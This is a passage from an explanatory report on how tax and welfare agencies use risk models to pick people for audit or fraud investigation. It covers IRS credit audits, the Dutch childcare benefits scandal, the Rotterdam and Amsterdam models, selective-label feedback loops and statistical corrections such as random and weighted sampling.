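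The IRS has reasons besides cost to audit credits. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which are payments they should not have made or made in the wrong amount. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. About two-thirds of EITC audits also take place before the IRS pays the refund, so it doesn't have to recover the money later.

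Political pressure has had a similar effect. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes how TIGTA, GAO and Congress responded to reports of improper payments by pressing the IRS for more EITC audits. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that the law sets only a minimum for random audits of EITC returns. It doesn't specify how many ordinary audits the IRS should aim at them, or require the IRS to prioritize wrongly claimed credits over other unpaid tax.

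The low cost of postal audits is also partly misleading. If a claimant does not reply, the IRS usually disallows the credit and closes the case. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75 percent of EITC postal audits ended against the claimant because the person didn't respond, sent too little evidence or never received the letter. Some of these people may have been entitled to the credit. NYU Law's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* cites suggestive evidence that eligible people lose credits because they cannot complete the audit process.

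Audits in which the taxpayer never responds make the selection system look better than it is. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the IRS counts them as changes to the tax owed, which lowers the no-change rate. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could end up selecting people who tend not to answer letters, whether or not they owe anything.

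Improper payments are a good reason to audit some credit claims. The low cost of these audits is a weaker reason to make such claims the main target, because part of the saving comes from shifting work onto claimants, who may be waiting for a frozen refund to pay the rent.

### What the IRS has changed

In May 2023, Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate that the agency did not and would not consider race when choosing whom to audit. In September, the IRS (2023) wrote that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits and had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

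According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them that year, down 53 percent from 183,607. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and, with the Social Security Administration, filled in many missing records of children's parents, though some are still missing, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers.

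Doing fewer EITC audits reduces the number of Black taxpayers audited, but does not by itself change who is most likely to be chosen. If the IRS had halved its 2014 audit rates for all claimants, the rate would have fallen from 3.00 to 1.50 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.52 percent for others. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been audited at nearly three times the rate of others.

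Two pilots could do more to change how the IRS selects claimants for audit. One uses machine learning to look for all kinds of EITC errors, as an alternative to the Dependent Database. The other began in August 2024 and selects claimants for audits of their business expenses, partly to test the finding that auditing larger, more complex cases would raise more money and reduce the racial gap. The IRS promised to publish the results, and TIGTA expected preliminary ones from the business pilot in June 2025. It is unclear whether the IRS has published any.

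TIGTA also found that the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the gap. Managers said they wanted to select people solely on their risk of noncompliance, but that criterion doesn't specify which kind of noncompliance. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

Any shift towards targeting total unpaid tax would require more examiners who can audit businesses, but the IRS has been losing auditors. In *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, Hood (2026) reported in September that audits still focused overwhelmingly on those two groups and that middle earners were the least likely to be audited.

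## What happened when welfare agencies scored claimants for fraud?

The Dutch benefits agency, the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam, and Sweden's social insurance agency ran four of the best-documented systems, and each withdrew its model amid evidence that it treated some groups worse than others. Accuracy was also disappointing in Amsterdam, where the model did no better than caseworkers, and in Rotterdam, where it did only modestly better than random selection. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did the most damage, but most of that harm came from how officials treated families once they were under suspicion, and officials had picked many of those families without using the agency's model.

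### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for childcare, and the state refunds part of the cost based on their income. For years the tax authority, which then ran the benefit, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021. People abroad mostly blame the scandal on a racist algorithm, partly because of Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), although that report also blamed harsh rules and how officials applied them.

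The algorithm was a risk classification model that the agency ran every month, just before payday, from April 2013 to November 2019. It scored new claims for childcare and rent benefit and changes to existing ones, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. One input was whether the claimant had Dutch citizenship, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported from Amnesty's research. From March 2016 at the latest, low incomes raised the score and high incomes lowered it, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the agency shut the model down permanently the same month. The regulator later fined the tax authority.

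A flag delayed the first payment on a new claim. People who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until an official finished the check. The agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counts nearly 93,000 flagged claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of them.

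The high hit rate partly reflects which claimants answered the agency's letters. In a sample of 600 flagged childcare claims, officials wrote to 448 claimants for more information, and 221 sent nothing or not enough. The law required the agency to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of a reply, but officials sent one to only 71 of the 221. As in the postal audits of tax credits in the United States, a claim could look wrong because the claimant had not answered a letter.

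The same study tried to separate the model's effect from the officials'. Staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 1,200 flagged files and 1,200 that the agency had selected in other ways. For childcare, the comparison group was claims that officials had checked mainly because the sums were large. The study found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly. Excluding people sampled because they were recognised victims of the scandal, 146 of 500 claimants in the model's group were recognised victims, against 145 of 500 in the comparison group.

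Being flagged may not have harmed many of them. In the model's group, 32 of the 100 people whose childcare benefit rose after the check were recognised victims, almost as many as the 35 of 100 whose payments officials stopped. Presumably many had been harmed in another year or by another investigation.

The study has limits. The agency was examining itself, though two outside professors reviewed the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. Nobody reassessed whether the original decisions were right, so officials may have treated both groups badly, even though the study shows they treated them alike.

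As the agency applied the rules, a family could lose its whole benefit over a missing signature or an unreported change in income. The law had no hardship clause, and until October 2019 the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the strict reading. Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary repayment plan. In some periods they applied that label automatically to debts above a certain amount. Nearly 12 percent of the flagged childcare claims received the label, compared with under 1 percent of the flagged rent claims, probably because childcare debts were larger.

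Officials also chose many targets themselves. An anti-fraud team targeted childcare agencies and treated their clients as suspects, assuming that 80 percent were guilty. In one Eindhoven case, visits to sixteen childminders turned up no evidence of fraud, but in April 2014 the tax authority still classified 317 clients of the agency involved as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual nationality.

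Of the more than 80,000 people the model had flagged, about 5,500 had been recognised as victims by January 2024. The parliamentary inquiry that reported a month later concluded that cabinet and parliament had fallen short, agencies had broken the law and the courts had failed to protect people (Dutch House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*). One of its six more detailed findings was that the use of data to fight fraud had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment.

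The number of victims is disputed. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to insiders whom NL Times (2026) cited in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated*. The state had counted parents as victims if it seemed to have stopped their benefit without sending a warning letter, and ministers kept staff from using the records of which letters had been sent. The finance ministry did not expressly deny the figure but said it could not know without reopening every file.

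Others are still waiting for extra compensation. The foundation that handles many of these claims settles about 300 a month and needs to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The state may also have to pay more. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

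### Rotterdam: a model that outsiders could test

Nobody outside the Dutch tax authority could rerun its model on real claimants, but journalists could do something close to that with Rotterdam's. After nearly two years of requests, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's model, its source code and, because of a mistake by the city, most of the training data.

Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated, on average, about the top 1,000 each year. The model combined 500 small decision trees and had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, some twenty measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Some of those flagged only had to show documents. Others got a home visit in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to work out how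 many people lived there. Small errors could lead to large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits.

To see how a single trait affected the score, the journalists made two copies of the training data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and changed nothing else. They ran the model on both and counted how many people scored above the city's high-risk threshold. People were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged when listed as women. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made a flag 2.2 times as likely.

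The method can also separate the effect of a trait from the effects of others that tend to go with it. Parents were about 1.7 times as likely to score as high risk as their share of the real data would suggest, but giving everybody one child gave a ratio of only 1.09. Most of the penalty on parents came through other inputs, such as the length of a past relationship. Penalties for different traits also added up, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man.

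Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that these findings don't prove the model was wrong about these groups. The city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so the journalists could not check whether people with higher scores had broken the rules more often. There is good reason to distrust the scores for young people, though, because only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless by far the most important input, and being young raised the score.

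The city's own evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21 percent of recipients had broken some rule, deliberately or not. If "50 percent more accurate" refers to the hit rate, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people would be investigated without any violation being found. Those 105 additional violations would be a real gain, but a small one for a system that used so much intimate data.

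Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the inputs four times and concluded that it could never make the model entirely free of bias. The model's code included a script for checking whether it over-selected certain groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script.

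### Amsterdam: a model built to be fair

Amsterdam began developing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. The city consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias before using it on anyone, and gave journalists several versions of it. The fullest accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

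Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications using 15 inputs, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of the city's existing investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and officials hoped to use the model to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

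The city then had to define fairness. The figures below are for its original model. A flag counts as wrong if city staff judged that the application did not need investigating.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
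| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but against Dutch applicants on the fourth, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken.

Better engineering would not have removed the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group whose applications need investigating and *f* the share of the remaining people whom the model wrongly flags. Then

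share flagged × share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f*,

because both sides equal the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. The table implies that *p* was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the others. If *f* is the same for both groups (and above zero), the right-hand side differs between them, so at least one of the two quantities on the left must differ as well. Any model that makes mistakes will be unfair by one of these measures if the groups differ in *p*.

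Amsterdam chose the second row. It wanted the number of needless investigations in each group to be proportional to the group's size. This is a reasonable choice, but with these values of *p*, it would mean that a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong had about a 30 percent higher chance of being flagged than a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong. And *p* depends on the judgment of city staff, who may have been harder on some groups than on others.

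In 2022 the city ran the model on a year of recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

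To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The model therefore learned a weaker link between wrongdoing and the inputs that correlated with being a migrant. The gap between the two nationality groups in the share of applicants wrongly flagged almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap between parents and everyone else, which the city had not been checking, also grew.

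In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates told the city to stop, writing that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city still ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot.

The pilot failed both of its tests. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was about as likely to be right. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

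The model flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally sent only about 7 percent of people for investigation. The city could have raised the cut-off. It is much less clear why the bias reversed, and Lighthouse Reports offers no firm explanation. The applicants may have differed from those in the training data, and with 1,600 applications split into groups, some of the change could be due to chance. The two accounts also disagree about whether a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, or whether the model had replaced that step, leaving no caseworker decisions to compare with the model's.

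In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. Staff who had wanted another year of testing conceded that they could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city estimated the cost at a little over €500,000. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had also measured bias in their decisions and has not corrected it.

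### Sweden, France and the United Kingdom

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning from at least 2013, according to Amnesty International. The model helped choose which claims to investigate for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. Claims with the highest scores went to fraud investigators with extensive powers, and payment could stop during the investigation. An inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat applicants equally, according to Computer Weekly, but the agency kept using it.

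Journalists later obtained the inspectorate's data. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that groups that have historically faced discrimination were also more likely to be selected when they had done nothing wrong. Amnesty International identified these groups by gender, foreign background, income and education. The official in charge of the algorithm replied that an investigation is no disadvantage because a person always makes the final decision, but some parents could not pay for basic necessities while they waited.

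The agency also refused to hand over its code, its list of inputs and its newer fairness tests, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. The data protection regulator, IMY, opened a case in June 2025. The agency then stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* closed the case without deciding whether the selection had been lawful. Decisions to demand repayment still rose in late 2025 and early 2026, mainly because the agency had hired more staff to handle them, according to Försäkringskassan's *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026).

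France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its scoring model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. Without an audit, the agency has little evidence to rebut them.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions did test its model for disparities. The model flags requests for advances on Universal Credit, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. In February 2024 the department found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not tested for race or sex. It kept the model, judging this reasonable, again on the ground that a person makes the final decision.

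In another British case, which involved no learned score, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families in 2025 because Home Office travel records suggested that they had left the country and not come back. Many had only been on holiday. Some families from Northern Ireland had flown home through Dublin, where the British records did not capture their return, and others had booked flights they never took. Payroll records would have shown that many of these parents were still working in the UK, but the authority had dropped that check to speed things up. It apologised and brought the check back. A simple rule applied to incomplete data had caused the kind of harm people fear from opaque models, and a fairness test like Amsterdam's might well have missed the problem, since the main fault was in the records.

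### The agencies' case for scoring

Welfare agencies have a duty to protect public money. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that fraud and error led it to overpay about £9.5 billion, or 3.3 percent of its benefit spending, in the year to March 2025. The Dutch benefits agency argues that it cannot check every claim by hand, so it needs some way to choose which ones to check. In late 2024 it was piloting a new selection model for rent benefit.

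Early checks can also help claimants. Rotterdam pointed out that recipients must report changes in income or household, and that the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more they have to repay. But checking everyone is intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant's home.

It is harder to say whether caseworkers choose more fairly, because Amsterdam is the only one of these agencies known to have measured it. Its caseworkers were also biased, but against different people than its AI system was. There are signs of unfairness elsewhere too. Rotterdam's officials had investigated whole groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and the Dutch anti-fraud team had assumed that every client of one childcare agency was guilty. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, responded to Amsterdam's decision by asking why "we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human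 agents".

A model repeats the same mistake on every claimant, month after month, while caseworkers differ and some of their errors cancel out. This consistency also makes a model easier to test, as the Rotterdam case showed, but testing helps claimants only if the agency does it and is willing to act on the result. The evidence from Amsterdam gave little reason to trust either the model or the caseworkers, and the money might have been better spent on finding out why so many investigations found nothing.

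### Which failures came from the model?

If each agency had drawn the same number of names by lot, some harms would not have occurred. Parents in the Netherlands without Dutch citizenship would have faced the same chance of a check as anyone else, and so would people in Rotterdam with poor Dutch. Those failures came from how the agencies selected people, and the agencies could have found them before launch, since they had the inputs on file and the tests were easy to run.

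Choosing whom to investigate by lottery would not have prevented the other harms. Reminders would still have gone unsent, one error could still have cost a family everything, and Swedish parents would still have gone without payments during an investigation. In the Netherlands, such failures did far more damage than the model's bias. They would have hurt people even if the model had been perfectly accurate, because the agency counted a family that had made a small mistake as correctly flagged.

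The two kinds of failure also made each other worse. Dutch officials could put a marker on a claimant's file that sent every later claim or change to a manual check. They had no clear instructions on when a marker was justified, and they added one in 39 percent of the model's childcare cases in the agency's sample and 31 percent of the comparison cases. One marker could lead to years of checks, although officials seldom asked for new evidence in the later ones. The agency has since deleted all markers more than a year old.

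## What happens when flagged cases become training data?

A model trained on past investigations learns about wrongdoing only where somebody has already looked, so it can keep a whole group of people under scrutiny, much as the Dutch markers did with single families. Mathematical models and simulations show that this feedback loop forms easily. There is little evidence from systems in use, partly because an agency would need random audits to detect the loop. The IRS has long run random audits, but the programme is much smaller now than in 2001.

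### Selective labels

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as "claimed wrongly" or "no change". Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have one. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, using the example of bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court can see whether a released defendant comes back for trial, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Medical researchers have studied a related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, which distorts estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy.

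An agency can handle its unexamined cases in two simple ways, and both bias the model. If it leaves them out of the training data, the model learns only about people like those the agency has already investigated. If it counts them as honest, the model learns to predict that people the agency overlooks are honest.

Statistical corrections have limits because officials often act on information that never enters the data. An inspector might audit a café after noticing that it is always full. The result is a poor guide to an unaudited café with an identical tax return, because the two differ in ways the return doesn't show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single answer, an analyst must assume that selection was unrelated to the outcome among cases that look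 the same on paper, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The economists who studied Italian tax audits made a similar assumption when they used late audits to estimate what earlier ones would have found.

### How the loop forms

In the simplest feedback loop, a group that nobody examines has no recorded wrongdoing. If a tax office has never audited a florist, its database contains no dishonest florists. A model trained on that database will probably score florists as low risk, so the office will go on ignoring them and won't collect the data that could show the model is wrong.

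Labels also depend on how hard the investigator looks. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS raises its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year to account for what even its most thorough audits miss. In an IRS pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally do the random audits reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different issues. If an agency sends its most experienced or suspicious staff to flagged cases, it will record more wrongdoing there even if flagged and unflagged people behave the same, though the Dutch benefits agency's study found no sign of this effect.

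Some cases are labeled as wrongdoing only because the person did not respond. The IRS, for example, counts an unanswered letter about a tax credit as a change to the tax owed. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25 to 36 percent of the audits selected by the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer did not respond. GAO warned that this could skew later selection, but it did not measure whether it had. IRS officials replied that earlier research had not suggested that many of these people were eligible for the credit. They also estimated that the records overstate noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others.

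The IRS plans these audits with a forecasting tool. In recent years it has set the tool to maximise the money an audit protects or brings in, rather than to minimise the no-change rate. That may not solve the problem, since a refund withheld from someone who never replied presumably counts as money protected. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate with and without these cases. The IRS said it would do so in June 2025, but in July 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

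Finally, labels become outdated. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes how fraudsters change their methods after being blocked or investigated, which engineers call adversarial drift. The old labels then describe methods that fraudsters have abandoned, while honest people who fit the old pattern still get flagged. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines the two problems in one mathematical framework, in which a model both changes how people behave and determines whose behaviour the next model can learn from. Laws and family circumstances change too, yet GAO found in 2024 that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores dated from 2001.

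### A worked example

Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, each break the rules 10 percent of the time. For historical reasons, the agency's records show 60 hits in group A and 40 in group B. The agency carries out 100 investigations a year.

If the agency divides its 100 investigations in proportion to recorded hits, 60 go to A and 40 to B. They find 6 and 4 new hits on average, so the records become 66 and 44, which is still 60:40. The new data seem to confirm the old split every year. If the agency instead sends all 100 to the group with more recorded hits, A gains 10 hits a year and B gains none.

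| | Hits if investigations follow the records (A:B) | A's share | Hits if all investigations go to the leader (A:B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60:40 | 60% | 60:40 | 60% |
| After 1 year | 66:44 | 60% | 70:40 | 64% |
| After 10 years | 120:80 | 60% | 160:40 | 80% |
| After 30 years | 240:160 | 60% | 360:40 | 90% |

The error comes from counting hits without counting investigations. If the original hits came from 600 investigations of A and 400 of B, the hit rate was 10 percent in both. After ten years of investigating only A, the agency has 160 hits from 1,600 investigations of A and 40 from 400 of B, still 10 percent for each.

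Dividing works here because the people investigated in this example are typical of their groups. If the agency had picked the most suspicious members of A and ordinary members of B, the two rates would not be comparable. Dividing also can't correct for investigators who searched one group harder or recorded silence as guilt.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that includes chance to study software that decides where to send patrols from crime records. In the model, an urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines where the only police officer goes, and is then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

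When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits going to A eventually settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the average is 60 percent, and 95 percent of runs end between about 50 and 70 percent. With 6 red and 4 black, the average is the same but the range widens to between 30 and 86 percent, because chance results in the first few visits matter more. In both cases, it is impossible to tell from the records that the areas have the same crime rate.

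When the crime rates differ, even by as little as 10 and 11 percent, the officer ends up going only to the area with the higher rate. Let *n* be the number of balls for an area and *λ* its crime rate. The chance that the next recorded crime is in B is

*n*ᴮ*λ*ᴮ / (*n*ᴬ*λ*ᴬ + *n*ᴮ*λ*ᴮ).

If *λ*ᴮ is higher than *λ*ᴬ, this is always more than B's existing share of the balls, so B's share tends to keep growing.

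With rates this close, however, it grows very slowly. If each area starts with 50 balls, B's share would be only about 56 percent by a rough calculation, compared with the correct 52 percent, once the urn holds eleven times its starting number of balls. The drift is faster when the rates are further apart or when the system discards old records, as many do.

Information that doesn't depend on patrols also helps a lot. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, in which the busier one should have received 56.7 percent of visits. When the urn recorded only crimes that police discovered, that district ended up with all the visits. When crimes reported by residents counted equally, their formula gives it about 60 percent. This result assumes that residents report crime accurately in both districts, and that patrols do not affect how much they report. Employers' records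 and tip-offs are comparable sources for tax and welfare agencies, but they can also be biased.

The correction is to discard records in proportion to how often police visit. If the officer goes to A on 90 percent of days, the system ignores 90 percent of the crimes found there and only 10 percent of those found in B. The chance of adding a ball is then 0.9 × *λ*ᴬ × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × *λ*ᴮ × 0.9 for B, so the records grow in proportion to the true crime rates. When Ensign and colleagues applied this correction to PredPol, a commercial policing system, its simulated predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split.

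Real crime patterns can weaken or hide the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems using crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but not steadily. In some, it stopped growing because the pattern of reported crime had shifted, drawing police to other neighbourhoods.

### Evidence from systems in use

All of these policing results come from simulations. To show the same effect in a working system, researchers would need to follow the system through several rounds of retraining and find out the truth about people it did not flag. None of the agencies discussed so far has published such a test.

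The Indian trial of a model for catching fictitious firms provides the closest evidence, since Barwahwala and colleagues attribute part of its disappointing result to selection bias. But the trial did not track a model retrained on its own flags.

Engineers who run fraud systems take the danger seriously. *ARMS* (2020) describes a tool for managing fraud rules and tests it on live data from two online merchants. It leaves transactions that the merchants' systems had automatically declined out of the training data, because nobody had confirmed they were fraudulent and learning from them would create a feedback loop. Online platforms have a partial check in users' appeals, but these mostly concern posts the platform has already acted on.

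Some of the IRS's main models are protected because they don't train on the cases they flag. The 1969 formula learns from random audits, not from the ordinary audits it helps select, and the newer corporate model doesn't learn from audit results at all. Critics have treated this as a weakness. In Stanford HAI's *How an Active Learning System Can Help Close the U.S. Tax Gap* (2020), the law professor Daniel Ho complained that regular audits gave "no consequent feedback" to improve selection. TIGTA has since recommended using the results of those audits. According to Accounting Today's *IRS plans better audits of large partnerships*, GAO made a similar criticism of the partnership models, which the IRS had also built without representative samples.

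The critics have a point, since thousands of audit results contain useful information. But if the IRS adds those results to the training data without also tracking how likely each return was to be selected, it could create the loop that its older formula avoids.

### Random audits and weighting

Random audits break the loop because they can reach people whom the model would never flag. The IRS's National Research Program sorts individual returns into groups by features such as income, self-employment and tax credits, and randomly selects some from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, while ordinary audits look at particular issues. The agency uses the results to train the 1969 formula, to help find new kinds of noncompliance, and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time.

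Random audits still depend on the examiners' skill, and they give little information about rare groups. IRS officials told GAO in December 2025 that the random audit programme had low coverage of people with incomes above $5 million and had not focused on income from partnerships and similar businesses, which provide much of the income of the rich.

An agency doesn't have to give everybody the same chance of selection. It can investigate suspicious cases more often, as long as it records the chances and corrects for them afterwards. The standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each result by the chance that the case had of being selected:

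estimated total = Σ *y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ,

where the sum covers the investigated cases, *y*ᵢ is what the investigation of case *i* found and *p*ᵢ is its chance of selection.

For example, suppose an agency has 1,000 claims and considers 100 of them suspicious. It gives each suspicious claim a 50 percent chance of investigation and each of the other 900 a 5 percent chance. It investigates 50 suspicious claims and finds 20 wrong. It also investigates 45 of the others and finds 3 wrong. The raw hit rate is 23 out of 95, or 24 percent. But each suspicious claim it investigated stands for 2 claims, and each of the others stands for 20. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 100 wrong claims, or 10 percent of the 1,000.

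The example also shows the method's main weakness. One more hit among the ordinary claims would have raised the estimate from 100 to 120. No weight can make up for a group having no chance of selection, so the method rules out the common practice of investigating only the highest scores. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this practice can stop a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud. It recommends choosing mostly high-scoring insurance claims and occasionally low-scoring ones.

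### Combining revenue and measurement

The IRS normally keeps its random audits separate from those meant to raise revenue. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. It treated the choice of audits as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better.

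Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first uses a random forest to predict how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. The agency can automatically select a few returns with the highest predictions for audit. The method turns the remaining predictions into weights and groups returns with similar weights into bins. It then draws a bin at random, giving bins with higher average weights a greater chance, and picks a return at random from that bin. A single setting controls how strongly the method favours high predictions. Because every return's chance of selection is known, the agency can use the Horvitz–Thompson correction to estimate the average underpayment across all taxpayers without bias.

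The team, which included IRS researchers, simulated this using the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. Each method selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year and received the results a year later. In the first two years, every method selected returns at random. The table shows averages over 20 runs. Bias is how far, on average, the estimates of mean underpayment were from the true figure, and spread is the standard deviation of those estimates. Both are percentages of the true figure.

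| How returns are selected | Tax found | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with some chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
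| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found 5 to 7 percent less tax than always choosing the highest predictions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied a lot. The second method in the table would usually come closest to the truth. Its typical error, counting both bias and variation, is about 10 percent, compared with 25 percent or more for Adaptive Bin Sampling.

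Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method, because government estimates have to be statistically defensible. In practice, an agency would not know how large its model's bias was, but it could reduce random variation by doing more audits. This argument is good when an agency does many thousands of audits a year, but weaker when it does only 600.

The simulation also gives some evidence against the feared loop. Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, so the model doesn't seem to have kept choosing the wrong people. But the conditions were favourable. The model started with two years of random audits, and the returns it chose from were themselves a random sample that changed every year. Its predictions were also noisy enough that the returns it picked often resembled a random selection. Henderson and colleagues warn that a larger population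 might need more deliberate exploration.

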